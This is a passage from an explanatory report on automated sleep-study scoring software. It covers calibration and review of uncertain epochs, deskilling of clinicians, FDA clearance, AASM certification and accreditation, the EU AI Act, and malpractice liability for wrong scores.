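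The Singapore researchers therefore propose a shorter review, which they expect to take about 15 minutes. The technologist would scan the sleep stages quickly, checking mainly where sleep and REM sleep begin, then look closely at arousals and types of apnea and ignore oxygen drops. They did not test this plan. It makes sense given their averages, but a quick scan could easily miss twelve scattered epochs of wake that the software had scored as sleep. Those six minutes would be enough to put our patient in the wrong severity class.

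A reviewer working quickly is also likely to concentrate on the events that the software has marked. In the home tests by Khadadah and colleagues, the technologist marked some hypopneas that the software did not. To find events like these, a reviewer has to read the parts of the airflow trace where the software has marked nothing, which is slow and the easiest part of the review to skip.

Software can also fail in ways that a person would notice immediately. In one case outside the Singapore study, an export error put a recording in microvolts instead of volts, and Neurobit's program did not detect the problem. The researchers say an expert would easily have caught it, but the expert would have to look at the traces as well as the results.

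### Sending the reviewer to the doubtful epochs

Another way to save time is to use the software's confidence to choose which epochs a person reviews. The confidence scores are easier to interpret if they are calibrated, meaning they match how often the labels are right. To check this, researchers group epochs by confidence and compare the labels with a human scorer's. If the software gave 200 epochs a confidence of about 0.9, the scorer should agree with about 180 of those labels. If she agrees with only 150, the software is overconfident, as neural networks often are.

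A simple correction, called temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j e^(z_j ÷ T)

The developer chooses T using recordings the network was not trained on, so that the probabilities fit the human labels as well as possible. Suppose the network gives an epoch probabilities of 0.90 for N2, 0.07 for N1 and 0.03 for N3. With T = 2, the probability of N2 falls to 0.68. The label stays the same because dividing every score by T doesn't change their order. A laboratory with different patients or equipment would need to check the calibration again, because the correction may not suit its recordings.

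The next step is to choose the doubtful epochs. The simplest method flags every epoch whose highest probability is below a threshold. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, instead used Shannon entropy, which takes all the probabilities into account:

H = −Σ_k p_k × log₂(p_k)

Entropy is 0 when one stage has all the probability, and about 2.32 when all five stages are equally likely. Our patient's disputed epoch, with 0.46 for N1, 0.41 for N2, 0.11 for wake and 0.02 for REM, has an entropy of about 1.51. An epoch with 0.99 for N1 and 0.01 for N2 has an entropy of 0.08. With either measure, a fixed threshold flags more epochs on a difficult night than on an easy one, unlike a fixed quota of epochs per night.

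The review figures that BaHammam and Almarshad cite come from a test of this approach at a hospital in Bern. The researchers there had 8,832 clinical recordings from patients aged 0 to 91. They retrained U-Sleep on some and tested it on others. More than 50 physicians had scored the recordings used for training and for the first test. Two further tests each used recordings scored by a single senior physician whose work was not used to train U-Sleep.

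The Bern researchers also trained a second network to flag possible errors in U-Sleep's labels. For each epoch, it learned to estimate the probability that U-Sleep had assigned to the physician's stage. If U-Sleep assigned 0.95 to N1 and 0.04 to N2, and the physician chose N2, the correct estimate was 0.04. Once trained, the network made these estimates without the physician's label, and a low estimate suggested that U-Sleep was wrong.

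In the first test, the second network rated a randomly chosen wrong label as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one about 86 percent of the time. Using U-Sleep's highest probability to measure doubt gave a figure of about 77 percent. The second network's advantage was smaller in the recordings from the two senior physicians.

Before any review, the kappa between U-Sleep and the physicians was 0.74 to 0.79. To raise it to 0.90, a physician would have had to review 25.6 percent of epochs in the first test, and 18.8 and 29.0 percent in the other two. To find 90 percent of the wrong labels, the physician would have had to review 45 to 50 percent of epochs, and to find 95 percent, nearly 60 percent. Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, similarly found, with a different network and 81 people, that reviewing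 half of the epochs uncovered about 90 percent of the errors.

The researchers in the Bern study simulated the physician's review by replacing the software's label for each flagged epoch with the one she had originally given. This assumes that she would choose the same stage again and that the software's suggestion wouldn't sway her. ScoreCraft gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The kappa of 0.90 also shows close agreement with only that one physician. A colleague with different scoring habits might agree with the corrected hypnogram no more than that colleague usually agrees with other scorers.

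### Errors made with high confidence

Suppose the software mislabels 20 percent of our patient's epochs, or 192 of 960. If reviewing the most doubtful half of the epochs finds 90 percent of these errors, about 19 wrong labels remain in the unreviewed half. Those could change his severity class if most of them were wake scored as sleep.

The method misses these errors because it relies on the network's own output to detect them. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the five stages, with no option for a signal that resembles none of them. An unusual patient or a faulty electrode can therefore produce a wrong stage with a high probability. Similarly, if nearly all the scorers of the training data labeled a certain pattern N2, the network will give N2 a high probability, even if the manual says otherwise.

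A second network does not completely solve this problem. The Bern researchers trained theirs to give low confidence to epochs that physicians had marked as unknown, which should help with disconnected electrodes. But their example night includes a short stretch that the network rated as reliable although the physician had scored it differently. Boira and colleagues explain that Somnolyzer's confidence score comes from the network's output probabilities, so an error made with high confidence could appear in green. Confidence in a sleep stage also does not show whether the software has missed a hypopnea.

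A reviewer can look for confident errors by checking a random sample of unflagged epochs, preferably without seeing the software's labels. But a small sample from one night gives little reassurance. If she checks 60 of 700 unflagged epochs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, or 35 epochs (3 ÷ 60 is a standard approximation for the 95 percent upper limit). Samples from many nights would give a much better estimate of how often the software is confidently wrong, but they wouldn't show which patients are affected.

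### Losing the skill to check

A technologist who only reviews the software's scores does less scoring and may get worse at it, but verifying those scores takes much the same skill as scoring by hand. AJMC's *Challenges in Implementing AI in Sleep Medicine Draw Focus at Sleep Conference* (2026) reports that Margarita Oks, a sleep physician who spoke at the SLEEP 2026 meeting, called deskilling one of the main problems with AI and cited the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues.

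That study examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced polyp-detecting AI, which was then on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

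AJMC's account of the talk describes a 6 percent decrease that led to more colon cancer and more deaths. The paper reports a drop of six percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate. Missing adenomas could plausibly lead to more cancers and deaths, but the study did not measure either.

Loss of skill may not fully explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening program during the study, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments didn't capture. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found unaided before its introduction. Something other than reliance on AI may therefore have lowered detection rates both with and without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*,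 a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

Pedersen and colleagues did not find the same effect in Norway. Across 5,013 examinations, experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of their examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the difference disappeared after adjustment, so they showed no loss of skill and no clear lasting improvement.

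The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a modest loss of skill. A sleep laboratory that uses autoscoring every day is closer to the Polish situation, although watching a live video for polyps is very different from reviewing a recording at one's own pace.

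Trainees could fail to develop the skill in the first place. Oks pointed out that doctors score 25 sleep studies during their one-year sleep fellowship, and that some may let AI do it for them. But learning with AI is not necessarily harmful. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists trained with AI later performed better than those trained without it. This is weak evidence because the study included only six doctors, and trainees may also learn more from software that points out polyps than from software that produces a completed hypnogram.

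Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues suggest testing cognitive forcing, which means making people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's output. In a sleep laboratory, fellows could score their 25 studies by hand first and then compare their labels with the software's. Experienced technologists could do the same with an occasional night. Each night would take about 70 minutes to score by hand at the Singapore rate, but it would give the laboratory an independent check on the software.

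## What do clearance, certification and accreditation require?

A sleep laboratory in the United States can use scoring software that has both FDA clearance and an AASM certificate, and can also hold AASM accreditation. Clearance lets a company sell the software. The certificate shows the software passed the AASM's test, and accreditation requires the laboratory to follow rules about who must check the scoring. A laboratory can have all three in place and still put our patient in the wrong severity class.

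### What 510(k) clearance shows

Scoring software usually reaches the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a similar product already on the market, called the predicate, and argues that its own product is "substantially equivalent". The FDA decides whether the two have the same intended use, and whether any technical differences raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. A product has to perform about as well as its predicate, but it doesn't have to reach a fixed level of accuracy common to all scoring programs.

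The amount of evidence needed for clearance depends on the product. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared Report Studio, a program for viewing recordings, scoring them by hand and writing reports, without relying on any clinical data. That is reasonable for a program that leaves the scoring to a person. Its predicate, the earlier device it was compared with, was for adults only, but Report Studio has no age limit, on the grounds that the clinician is responsible for applying the right rules to a child. Companies that sell automatic scoring do submit agreement figures, which the FDA publishes in a summary written by the company.

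In its clearance letters, the FDA reminds companies that a finding of equivalence doesn't mean the product meets the other requirements of federal law. It also tells them that only some later changes need a new 510(k). The manufacturer must review, approve and document the other changes itself. A laboratory can therefore receive an update that the FDA has not examined.

### DeepRESP and the patients it underrates

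In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared version 2.0 of DeepRESP, a cloud program from Nox Medical, for patients aged 18 and over. The program scores sleep stages, arousals and breathing events, then passes the results to other software where a person can edit them. Its indications for use, which define the uses the FDA has cleared, include the sentence "All output is subject to verification by a medical professional."

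The summary reports how often DeepRESP put patients on the same side of an AHI cut-off as the reference scoring did. Positive agreement is the share of patients at or above the cut-off in the reference scoring whom DeepRESP also placed there. Negative agreement is the equivalent for patients below the cut-off.

| Version and cut-off | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Overall agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
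| 2.0, AHI of 5 or more | 87.7% | 76.5% | 87.3% |
| 1.0, AHI of 5 or more | 87.5% | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| 2.0, AHI of 15 or more | 71.9% | 94.8% | 78.2% |
| 1.0, AHI of 15 or more | 74.1% | 94.7% | 81.5% |

A reader can work out from these percentages how sick the test patients were. The share of them at or above a cut-off is

share = (negative agreement − overall agreement) ÷ (negative agreement − positive agreement)

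For version 2.0 and a cut-off of 15, this gives (94.8 − 78.2) ÷ (94.8 − 71.9) = 0.72, so about 72 of every 100 patients had an AHI of 15 or more. DeepRESP put about 20 of those 72 below the cut-off and only one or two of the other 28 above it. Nearly all its errors at the threshold for CPAP were underestimates, as in the Kuwaiti home tests. A clinician who knew this would look harder for missed events in a patient scored just below 15 than for false events in a patient scored just above it.

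At the cut-off of 5, the same formula gives 96 percent. The negative agreement of 76.5 percent is therefore based on very few people without sleep apnea, and the true figure could easily be somewhat different.

Nox Medical updated its models for version 2.0 to improve performance, but positive agreement at the threshold of 15 was lower than for version 1.0. The formula puts 72 percent of patients at 15 or more for version 2.0 and 64 percent for version 1.0, so the figures evidently come from different groups of patients. The lower agreement therefore doesn't show that the update made the program worse.

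### SOMNUM and a target it missed

In August 2023, the FDA (2023) cleared version 1.1.2 of SOMNUM, a program from the Korean company HoneyNaps, for adults. SOMNUM is not the same as SOMNUS, the research system from the accuracy tests. HoneyNaps tested SOMNUM on 48 recordings with about 44,000 epochs. The reference for each epoch was the label chosen by at least two of three technologists. SOMNUM matched the reference sleep stage in 87.5 percent of epochs, with a kappa of 0.82, and found 94 percent of the epochs that contained a breathing event.

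However, this version of SOMNUM could not tell an apnea from a hypopnea. The indications for use therefore require a physician to score both by hand, and they state that the program "should not be used for management decisions". A laboratory that prescribed CPAP based on SOMNUM's unedited breathing events would exceed the use the FDA cleared.

The AHI results show how flexible the comparison can be. HoneyNaps had a target range for the differences between SOMNUM and the human scorers, from −20 to +7 events per hour. The actual differences ranged from −7 to +18, well over the upper limit. HoneyNaps then compared the largest differences regardless of direction, 18 against 20, and counted the result as a pass. A difference of 18 could change an AHI from 4 (normal) to 22 (moderate).

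HoneyNaps also excused several shortfalls on the grounds that human scorers differ by around 15 percent, but that variation doesn't excuse errors that run consistently in one direction.

The FDA has since cleared a newer version, Somnum v3.0. The AASM news item *FDA clears HoneyNaps Somnum v3.0 sleep analysis software* describes automatic detection of hypopneas and obstructive, central and mixed apneas. A laboratory has to know which version it runs to know what the FDA has cleared the program to do.

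### Large tests, small tests and tests against other software

The amount of test data varies widely. According to FDA records republished by the consultancy Innolitics, EnsoData used recordings from 100 adults and 47 patients aged 13 to 17 for a 2021 clearance of EnsoSleep, and Philips used 1,204 recordings from four studies for the 2020 clearance of Sleepware G3, the product that contains Somnolyzer. The Philips clearance limited Somnolyzer's automatic scoring to adults, so it didn't cover the use that produced the good results in Spanish children.

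EnsoSleep's positive agreement at an AHI of 15 or more was 94.0 percent in adults, compared with 95 percent for its predicate, an earlier version of the same program. The Innolitics summary of the test suggests that EnsoSleep could have scored up to 10 percentage points below its predicate and still passed. A margin like this is sensible for a single comparison because small samples produce chance differences. But if two successive versions each scored 10 points below the version before, agreement could fall from 95 to 75 percent without either version failing. This is a weakness of the method, not of EnsoSleep, which scored only one point lower.

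Some companies compare their software with another company's software instead of with human scorers. The developers of Hypnos, a scoring program for hospitals and clinics, compared its output with EnsoSleep's on 42,972 epochs and found agreement above 80 percent for every type of event, according to Innolitics' *Hypnos (369054-200)*. The makers of NEAT, a sleep-staging program, also used EnsoSleep as the standard, according to Innolitics.

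This is cheaper than paying three technologists to score every night, but errors can accumulate. If a new program agrees with EnsoSleep on 90 percent of epochs, and EnsoSleep agrees with technologists on 90 percent, the new program might agree with the technologists on only 80 percent. If both programs make the same mistake, the comparison counts it as agreement.

### Why scoring software remains a medical device

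In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA reissued its guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance is not legally binding, but the statute itself sets the conditions for the exclusion.

A company must meet four conditions to escape device regulation. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the text, lists them:

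- The software must not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a system that acquires signals.
- It must display, analyze or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
- The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

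Sleep-scoring software fails the first condition because it analyzes signals from electrodes, belts and airflow sensors. The FDA gives the example of software that detects abnormal rhythms in a heart trace, and finding arousals in an EEG is a similar task. The January revision therefore changed little for scoring software. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, says the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift in general either.

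The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation only helps to decide which software is exempt from device regulation. It doesn't ban software whose reasoning users can't inspect, or require the maker of a regulated program to explain its labels. A program that analyzes EEG is still regulated as a device even if the company adds explanations.

Software that does not process the signals could be exempt, even if it uses numbers that scoring software produced. Suppose a program uses our patient's AHI of 15.2 and his symptoms to draft a recommendation for CPAP. The guidance treats a comparable radiology program leniently if it works from the radiologist's written findings and a professional revises and finalizes the draft. A radiology program that also analyzed the image would remain a device. The sleep program might therefore need no FDA review, although it would repeat any error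 in the AHI.

### The AASM's certification program

The AASM argues that clearance is only part of what clinicians need. Its *Autoscoring Certification Program* says that the 510(k) process compares products and does not validate them. It adds that applications tend to rely on data the companies collected themselves, which may include small samples, routine cases and bench tests. SOMNUM's sample was small, at 48 recordings, though Philips's had 1,204.

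The AASM certifies scoring software through an independent test, which it opened to applicants in 2026. The program grew out of a pilot that began in 2023, covered only sleep stages and used a limited set of recordings. The new program covers sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and leg movements, and a company can seek certification for any one of them or all four. According to the AASM, the software must have 510(k) clearance or be going through the clearance process, and it must be able to score a full night from the raw recording.

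The test uses more than 140 recordings of adults from accredited sleep centers, and a panel of 14 registered sleep technologists supplies the reference scoring. A certificate lasts three years and lets the company use the AASM's mark in its advertising. EnsoSleep version 8.3 holds full certification from October 2026 to October 2029, and the AASM lists no other certified product.

This is a clear improvement on a company's own test, because the company chooses neither the recordings nor the scorers. But the AASM's public description of the program contains no pass marks and no results for EnsoSleep. The AASM promises accuracy "comparable to manual scoring by humans", which could mean many things because human scorers differ so much. A clinician can't tell from the certificate whether EnsoSleep matched the best of the 14 technologists or the worst, or how often it put patients in the right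 severity class. Companies can ask the AASM about the standards by email, and a laboratory could reasonably ask EnsoData for its results before buying.

Even with published results, 140 patients would give only a rough estimate of agreement. If a program and the panel agreed on the severity class of 80 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 73 to 87 percent. Results for smaller groups, such as patients with Parkinson's disease, would be much less certain.

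The certificate also covers only some of EnsoSleep's uses. The test recordings are all of adults, but the FDA has cleared EnsoSleep for patients aged 13 and up, according to AASM's *EnsoData receives FDA 510(k) clearance of new EnsoSleep features*. EnsoSleep also scores home tests, but the program certifies software only on full laboratory studies.

Updates are a further problem, because software can change a lot in three years. Feige, Benz and colleagues (2025) explain in *About Digitalisation and AI, Data Protection, Data Exchange, Data Mining* that training can produce many networks that perform similarly overall but behave differently on cases that fall between the clear examples. A retrained EnsoSleep might do equally well on the AASM's test and still give our patient a different AHI. The certificate names version 8.3, so a laboratory that installs a later version should ask whether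 the certificate still applies.

### The accreditation standards

Clearance and certification cover the software, while accreditation covers the laboratory. AASM's *Standards for Accreditation* (2026), which the academy updated in June, contains four rules that apply directly to automated scoring.

| Standard | What it requires | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L-2 | A specialist board-certified in sleep medicine performs the interpretation or reviews it | I |
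| L-20 | Every epoch of every PSG has scoring for sleep stage, arousals, breathing events and limb movements | II |
| L-22 | Qualified staff verify and edit computer-assisted scoring before interpretation | II |
| N-24 | The laboratory checks each scorer's agreement with a specialist every quarter | II |

If a laboratory breaks a Category I rule, the AASM has immediate cause to deny or revoke its accreditation. If it breaks a Category II rule, the AASM can grant accreditation on condition that the laboratory fixes the problem by a deadline, unless it has broken more than ten such rules. A laboratory that accepted software scores without any check would therefore probably get time to correct this, but it could lose accreditation at once if no board-certified specialist had interpreted or reviewed its studies.

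Under L-22, only a registered or certified sleep technologist, a respiratory therapist with a sleep specialty, or a board-certified sleep specialist may verify the software's scoring. N-13 lets staff without these credentials score a study by hand under supervision. Taken literally, these rules let a supervised trainee score our patient's whole night by hand but not verify the software's scoring of it. This makes some sense, because a trainee who is still learning to recognize stage N1 may not notice when the software scores it wrongly.

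The specialist's interpretation adds another look at the recording, because it includes reviewing the raw data. A physician who reads only the summary page has not interpreted the study. But L-2 also lets someone else write the interpretation for the specialist to review, and the standards don't specify how much of the raw recording the specialist must look at in that case.

Accreditation is voluntary, and the AASM is one of several bodies that offer it. The AASM accredits about 2,300 sleep centers, and its standards bind those centers as organizations, but not software companies or doctors who work elsewhere. The standards don't require a laboratory to use certified software. A court could still treat a breach of the standards as evidence of negligence.

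### What "verified" means in practice

The standards don't define "verified". A technologist could sincerely report having verified the scoring after comparing every label with the traces and searching the unmarked stretches for missed events, or after only scrolling through the hypnogram and fixing whatever looked odd.

The word "edited" most sensibly means that a technologist must correct the errors she finds, since a literal reading would require her to change something even when the software had made no mistakes. It doesn't specify how carefully she must look for them.

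L-22 requires a person to be involved. L-20 requires every epoch to be scored but doesn't specify who or what does the scoring, so software that labels all 960 epochs arguably satisfies it.

The uncertainty matters most for faster reviews, such as the Singapore researchers' quick scan and the Bern group's check of only the doubtful epochs. A label is hard to call verified if nobody has compared it with the signals, so reviewing only the flagged epochs probably does not meet L-22. A quick look at every epoch, with closer attention to the flagged ones, is easier to defend. The AASM, which reserves the right to interpret its own standards, could settle the question by publishing a minimum procedure.

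Until then, a laboratory can write its own rules in the manual of policies and procedures that the standards already require each location to keep. For automated scoring, the manual could require the technologist to page through the whole night, read the airflow trace wherever the software has marked nothing, and rescore the study if the AHI is within one or two events of a cut-off. Our patient's study would qualify for rescoring whether the software reported an AHI of 14.8 or 15.2.

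L-22 also applies only to PSG. The section on home sleep apnea tests has no matching rule. The devices must have FDA clearance or approval and must let staff view and edit the raw data, and a board-certified specialist must interpret the test or review the interpretation. An accredited center could argue that nobody has to verify a home test's automatic scoring before it reaches the specialist, who would then be the only person to check it. With a device like the one in Kuwait, that specialist would have to find the roughly six events per hour that the device missed.

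### Quarterly agreement checks

N-24 requires the laboratory to compare each scorer's labels every quarter with those of its director or another board-certified specialist, using 200 consecutive epochs from each of three studies. That makes 2,400 epochs a year, or two and a half nights like our patient's. The scorer must not see the specialist's labels or those of the other technicians. Participation in the AASM's inter-scorer program also satisfies the requirement.

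The laboratory reports the result as percent agreement and sets its own minimum. Percent agreement is a poor measure for events, because a technologist who marked none could still agree with the specialist on most epochs. The standard partly makes up for this by also requiring laboratories to compare the number of obstructive apneas, central apneas and hypopneas, where a count of zero would stand out.

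N-24 was written for human scorers and doesn't require anyone to test the software. It also doesn't specify whether technologists must score the test epochs from scratch or may start from the software's labels. The result will mostly measure the software if they start from its labels, while scoring from scratch will show how well they score but not how well they catch the software's errors. The laboratory could also compare the software's scoring of the same epochs with the specialist's, which is the expensive part and which the laboratory has to pay for anyway.

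The AASM's latest position statement on AI, which updates one from 2020, goes further than the accreditation rules on this point. In *Artificial intelligence in sleep medicine*, Oks, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) describe ensuring "ongoing accuracy after implementation" as a condition of responsible use, and insist that AI must be a partner to clinicians and not replace their oversight. They also expect new case law to affect the legal risks for clinicians and sleep centers. However, the accreditation standards only recommend that centers follow the AASM's position statements, so a center can keep its accreditation without ever measuring whether its software still works as well as it did when it was bought.

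### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Feige and colleagues, who work at a German university hospital, think many medical uses would be high-risk unless a human expert remains involved in the decision. They expect that the high-risk duties would not apply to sleep diagnostics, but think the rules on disclosing the use of AI would apply.

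Feige and colleagues are probably too optimistic about the high-risk duties. Under Article 6 of the Act, AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs such an assessment, whether or not a clinician reviews the output. The separate disclosure rules that Feige and colleagues mention deal mainly with chatbots, artificial media and emotion recognition, and are less relevant to a program that labels sleep stages.

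If scoring software is high-risk, its maker must supply instructions that explain its intended purpose, accuracy and known limitations. This would give European clinicians a legal basis for demanding some of the information that BaHammam and Almarshad want researchers to report. The maker must also design the software so that a person can oversee it effectively. Article 14 mentions automation bias and requires that this person be able to disregard or override the software's output. Hospitals and clinics must assign the oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

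The American rules specify which credentials the reviewer must hold, while the European rules focus on whether the software enables the reviewer to disagree with its scoring. Neither sets a minimum review time or a number of epochs to review.

European clinics can't yet rely on these duties. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and they now begin on December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date probably applies to scoring software, because the EU intended it for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

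## Who is liable when a wrong score harms a patient?

Clearance and accreditation do not compensate a patient harmed by a wrong score. In the United States, the patient would normally have to sue, and could sue the physician, the technologist, the sleep center and the software company together. Ramesh Sachdeva, a sleep physician with a law degree, discussed the problem at the SLEEP 2025 meeting. In HCPLive's *Legal Gray Areas of AI in Sleep Medicine* (2025), speaking for himself and not the AASM, he says there is no easy answer to who is responsible for an AI's error. He says liability depends on the case, including whether the algorithm works independently or supports a clinician's decision, and that precedent is still developing.

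No published court decision appears to address automated sleep scoring. In *Duffey v. Sleep Center of Longview* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2020), a woman's estate lost its appeal against a sleep center and its physician, but the judgment doesn't mention software. The closest guidance comes from cases about other kinds of software. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or ordinary software, some of them outside health care. They found that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from older software, which makes the older cases more useful as analogies.

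### The four elements of negligence

Suppose the software gave our patient an AHI of 9, the technologist accepted it and the physician signed the report. Nobody prescribed CPAP, and a year later he fell asleep at the wheel and was badly hurt. In an article for the AASM's magazine, Sachdeva uses a missed diagnosis of sleep apnea as an example of a malpractice claim. The patient must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, as would a patient wrongly diagnosed with sleep apnea.

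| Element | Missed sleep apnea | False diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Those who tested him owed him reasonable care | The same |
| Breach | A careful reviewer would have found the missing events | A careful reviewer would have deleted the false events |
| Causation | Treatment would have followed and prevented the crash | He would have avoided the treatment or kept his job |
| Damage | Injuries, medical bills, lost earnings | Needless treatment, lost earnings |

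The patient can usually prove duty easily, since courts generally accept that a doctor who interprets a test owes the patient reasonable care even if they never meet. It is less clear whether she also owes a duty to strangers. The Hospitalist explains that a doctor is usually liable only to her own patient, but people injured by drivers with medical conditions have successfully sued the drivers' doctors for failing to diagnose, treat or warn. If our patient's truck hit another car, the other driver might also have a claim, depending on the state.

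A court decides whether a clinician breached the standard of care by comparing their conduct with what a reasonably careful clinician of the same specialty would have done. A wrong score is not automatically a breach, because careful scorers also make mistakes. Experts have to testify about what a careful reviewer would have noticed, and they may cite the accreditation standards. Mello and Guha point out that algorithms work better for some groups of patients than for others, which makes it hard to prove that a physician should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. Published figures can make this easier to prove. For example, a physician who uses DeepRESP could learn from its FDA summary that the software put more than a quarter of patients with an AHI of 15 or more below that cut-off.

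Damage means an actual injury or loss, so a patient has no claim if a wrong score caused neither. The worst harm from missed apnea may come from surgery rather than driving. The Professional Negligence Law Reporter describes a 16-year-old with chronic snoring who died two days after a surgeon removed her tonsils and adenoids and sent her home with an opioid. Her father sued, alleging that the surgeon should have ordered a sleep study first. A falsely low AHI could cause similar harm if it reassured the surgeon.

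### Causation when experts would have scored the night differently

Our patient has to show that careful scoring would probably have prevented the crash, which in most states means a chance above 50 percent. Preventing it would have required a careful reviewer to report an AHI of at least 15, the doctor to prescribe CPAP, the patient to use it, and the treatment to keep him awake that day.

In the close case, the software reported 14.8 and his lawyer argues for 15.2. We can assume, with invented figures, that six in ten careful scorers would have put him at 15 or above and that the other three steps have chances of 90, 70 and 80 percent. The chance that careful scoring would have prevented the crash is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.30, well short of what he needs. If the software instead reported 9 and almost every expert finds more than 30, the first two steps are nearly certain and the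 chance is about 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Juries don't multiply probabilities like this, but the example shows how much a borderline score weakens his case, even before anyone discusses CPAP.

The defense can also easily find an expert who agrees with the software, since any two scorers in the ten-scorer study disagreed on a patient's severity class about a quarter of the time. A score that many careful people would have given is weak evidence of both carelessness and causation.

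Even a physician who blatantly breached her duty of care may not have caused the patient's harm. If she signed the report without opening the recording, but a careful review would still have produced an AHI below 15, her carelessness made no difference to the patient. The defense might also argue that a careful reviewer could have missed the same events, since technologists in experiments failed to correct many of the wrong labels they were shown.

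The patient does have one advantage, because experts can score his recording again years later. ProAssurance describes a trial over a death after surgery, in which the plaintiff's attorneys alleged that the deceased had sleep apnea and that an anesthesiologist had failed to diagnose and treat it. The defense replied that only an overnight study could establish the diagnosis, and the deceased had never had one. Our patient has had that study, but an expert who knows about the crash may look harder for hypopneas than a technologist would on an ordinary day. Several scorers who didn't know the outcome and received his recording mixed in with others would make better witnesses.

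The later steps may need other experts. Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026) summarizes a case in which a hospital doctor testified that a colleague should have consulted a vascular surgeon, and that the surgeon would have prevented the harm. The court found no substantial evidence of causation. By analogy, a technologist who can show that the AHI was wrong probably can't establish what CPAP would have done for the patient. Some states are more lenient about causation. Pennsylvania courts, for instance, can let a jury decide a case on expert testimony that the carelessness increased the risk of harm.

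In a false-diagnosis case, experts may disagree about the disease as well as the score. The Hospitalist reports a study in Lausanne in which 50 percent of men and 23 percent of women aged 40 or older met the criteria for sleep apnea. It quotes Dirk Pevernagie, a researcher in Ghent, who says there is no real evidence for those criteria. A man who lost his driving job over an AHI of 15.2 would have trouble proving that he never had sleep apnea, because half the men his age might meet the criteria. He might do better to argue that a correct score would have put him in the mild range and that his employer would then have kept him on.

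### The nearest case: a heart test labeled normal

The closest analogy is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 decision of the Alabama Supreme Court. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a heart-screening clinic because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into software that labeled each result normal or abnormal. It labeled his ultrasound measurements normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

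One of the clinic's two physicians testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before the death. A sleep physician who read the AHI and signed the report without looking at the traces would be in much the same position.

The widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed, partly because her own experts blamed the clinic. A cardiologist testified that the program was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a 29-year-old. Her complaint did not allege that HeartWise designed the program negligently, and the court held that interpreting the results was not HeartWise's responsibility. A scoring company could make a similar argument if a clinic used its software on a child when the FDA had cleared it only for adults.

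The Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its physicians on procedural grounds, because the clinic and physicians had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. Mello and Guha describe the case as going to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinized the software's recommendation or reached the right decision themselves. They describe the allegation fairly, but the court did not decide whether it was correct, so the case isn't a precedent that physicians are negligent if they rely on software.

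The court still allowed a fraud claim against HeartWise over its website advertising, because it found enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the advertising. A company that advertised its scoring as needing no review might likewise find it harder to blame a clinician for not reviewing the scores.

### The physician and the technologist

The interpreting physician is the most obvious person to sue, because she signed the report and malpractice law already covers her work. She can't escape liability just by showing that someone else produced the labels. In a Pennsylvania radiology case, a doctor had ordered a chest X-ray, but two of the physicians who testified said the technologist had taken an abdominal one, and a third called it a hybrid of the two. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the claim against the radiologist could go to the jury because an expert said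 she had failed to recognize an inadequate study and order more views. The expert didn't have to say that she had misread the image she was given.

If our patient's airflow sensor slipped for half the night, a physician might be negligent for interpreting the study instead of repeating it, even if each of the software's labels was defensible.

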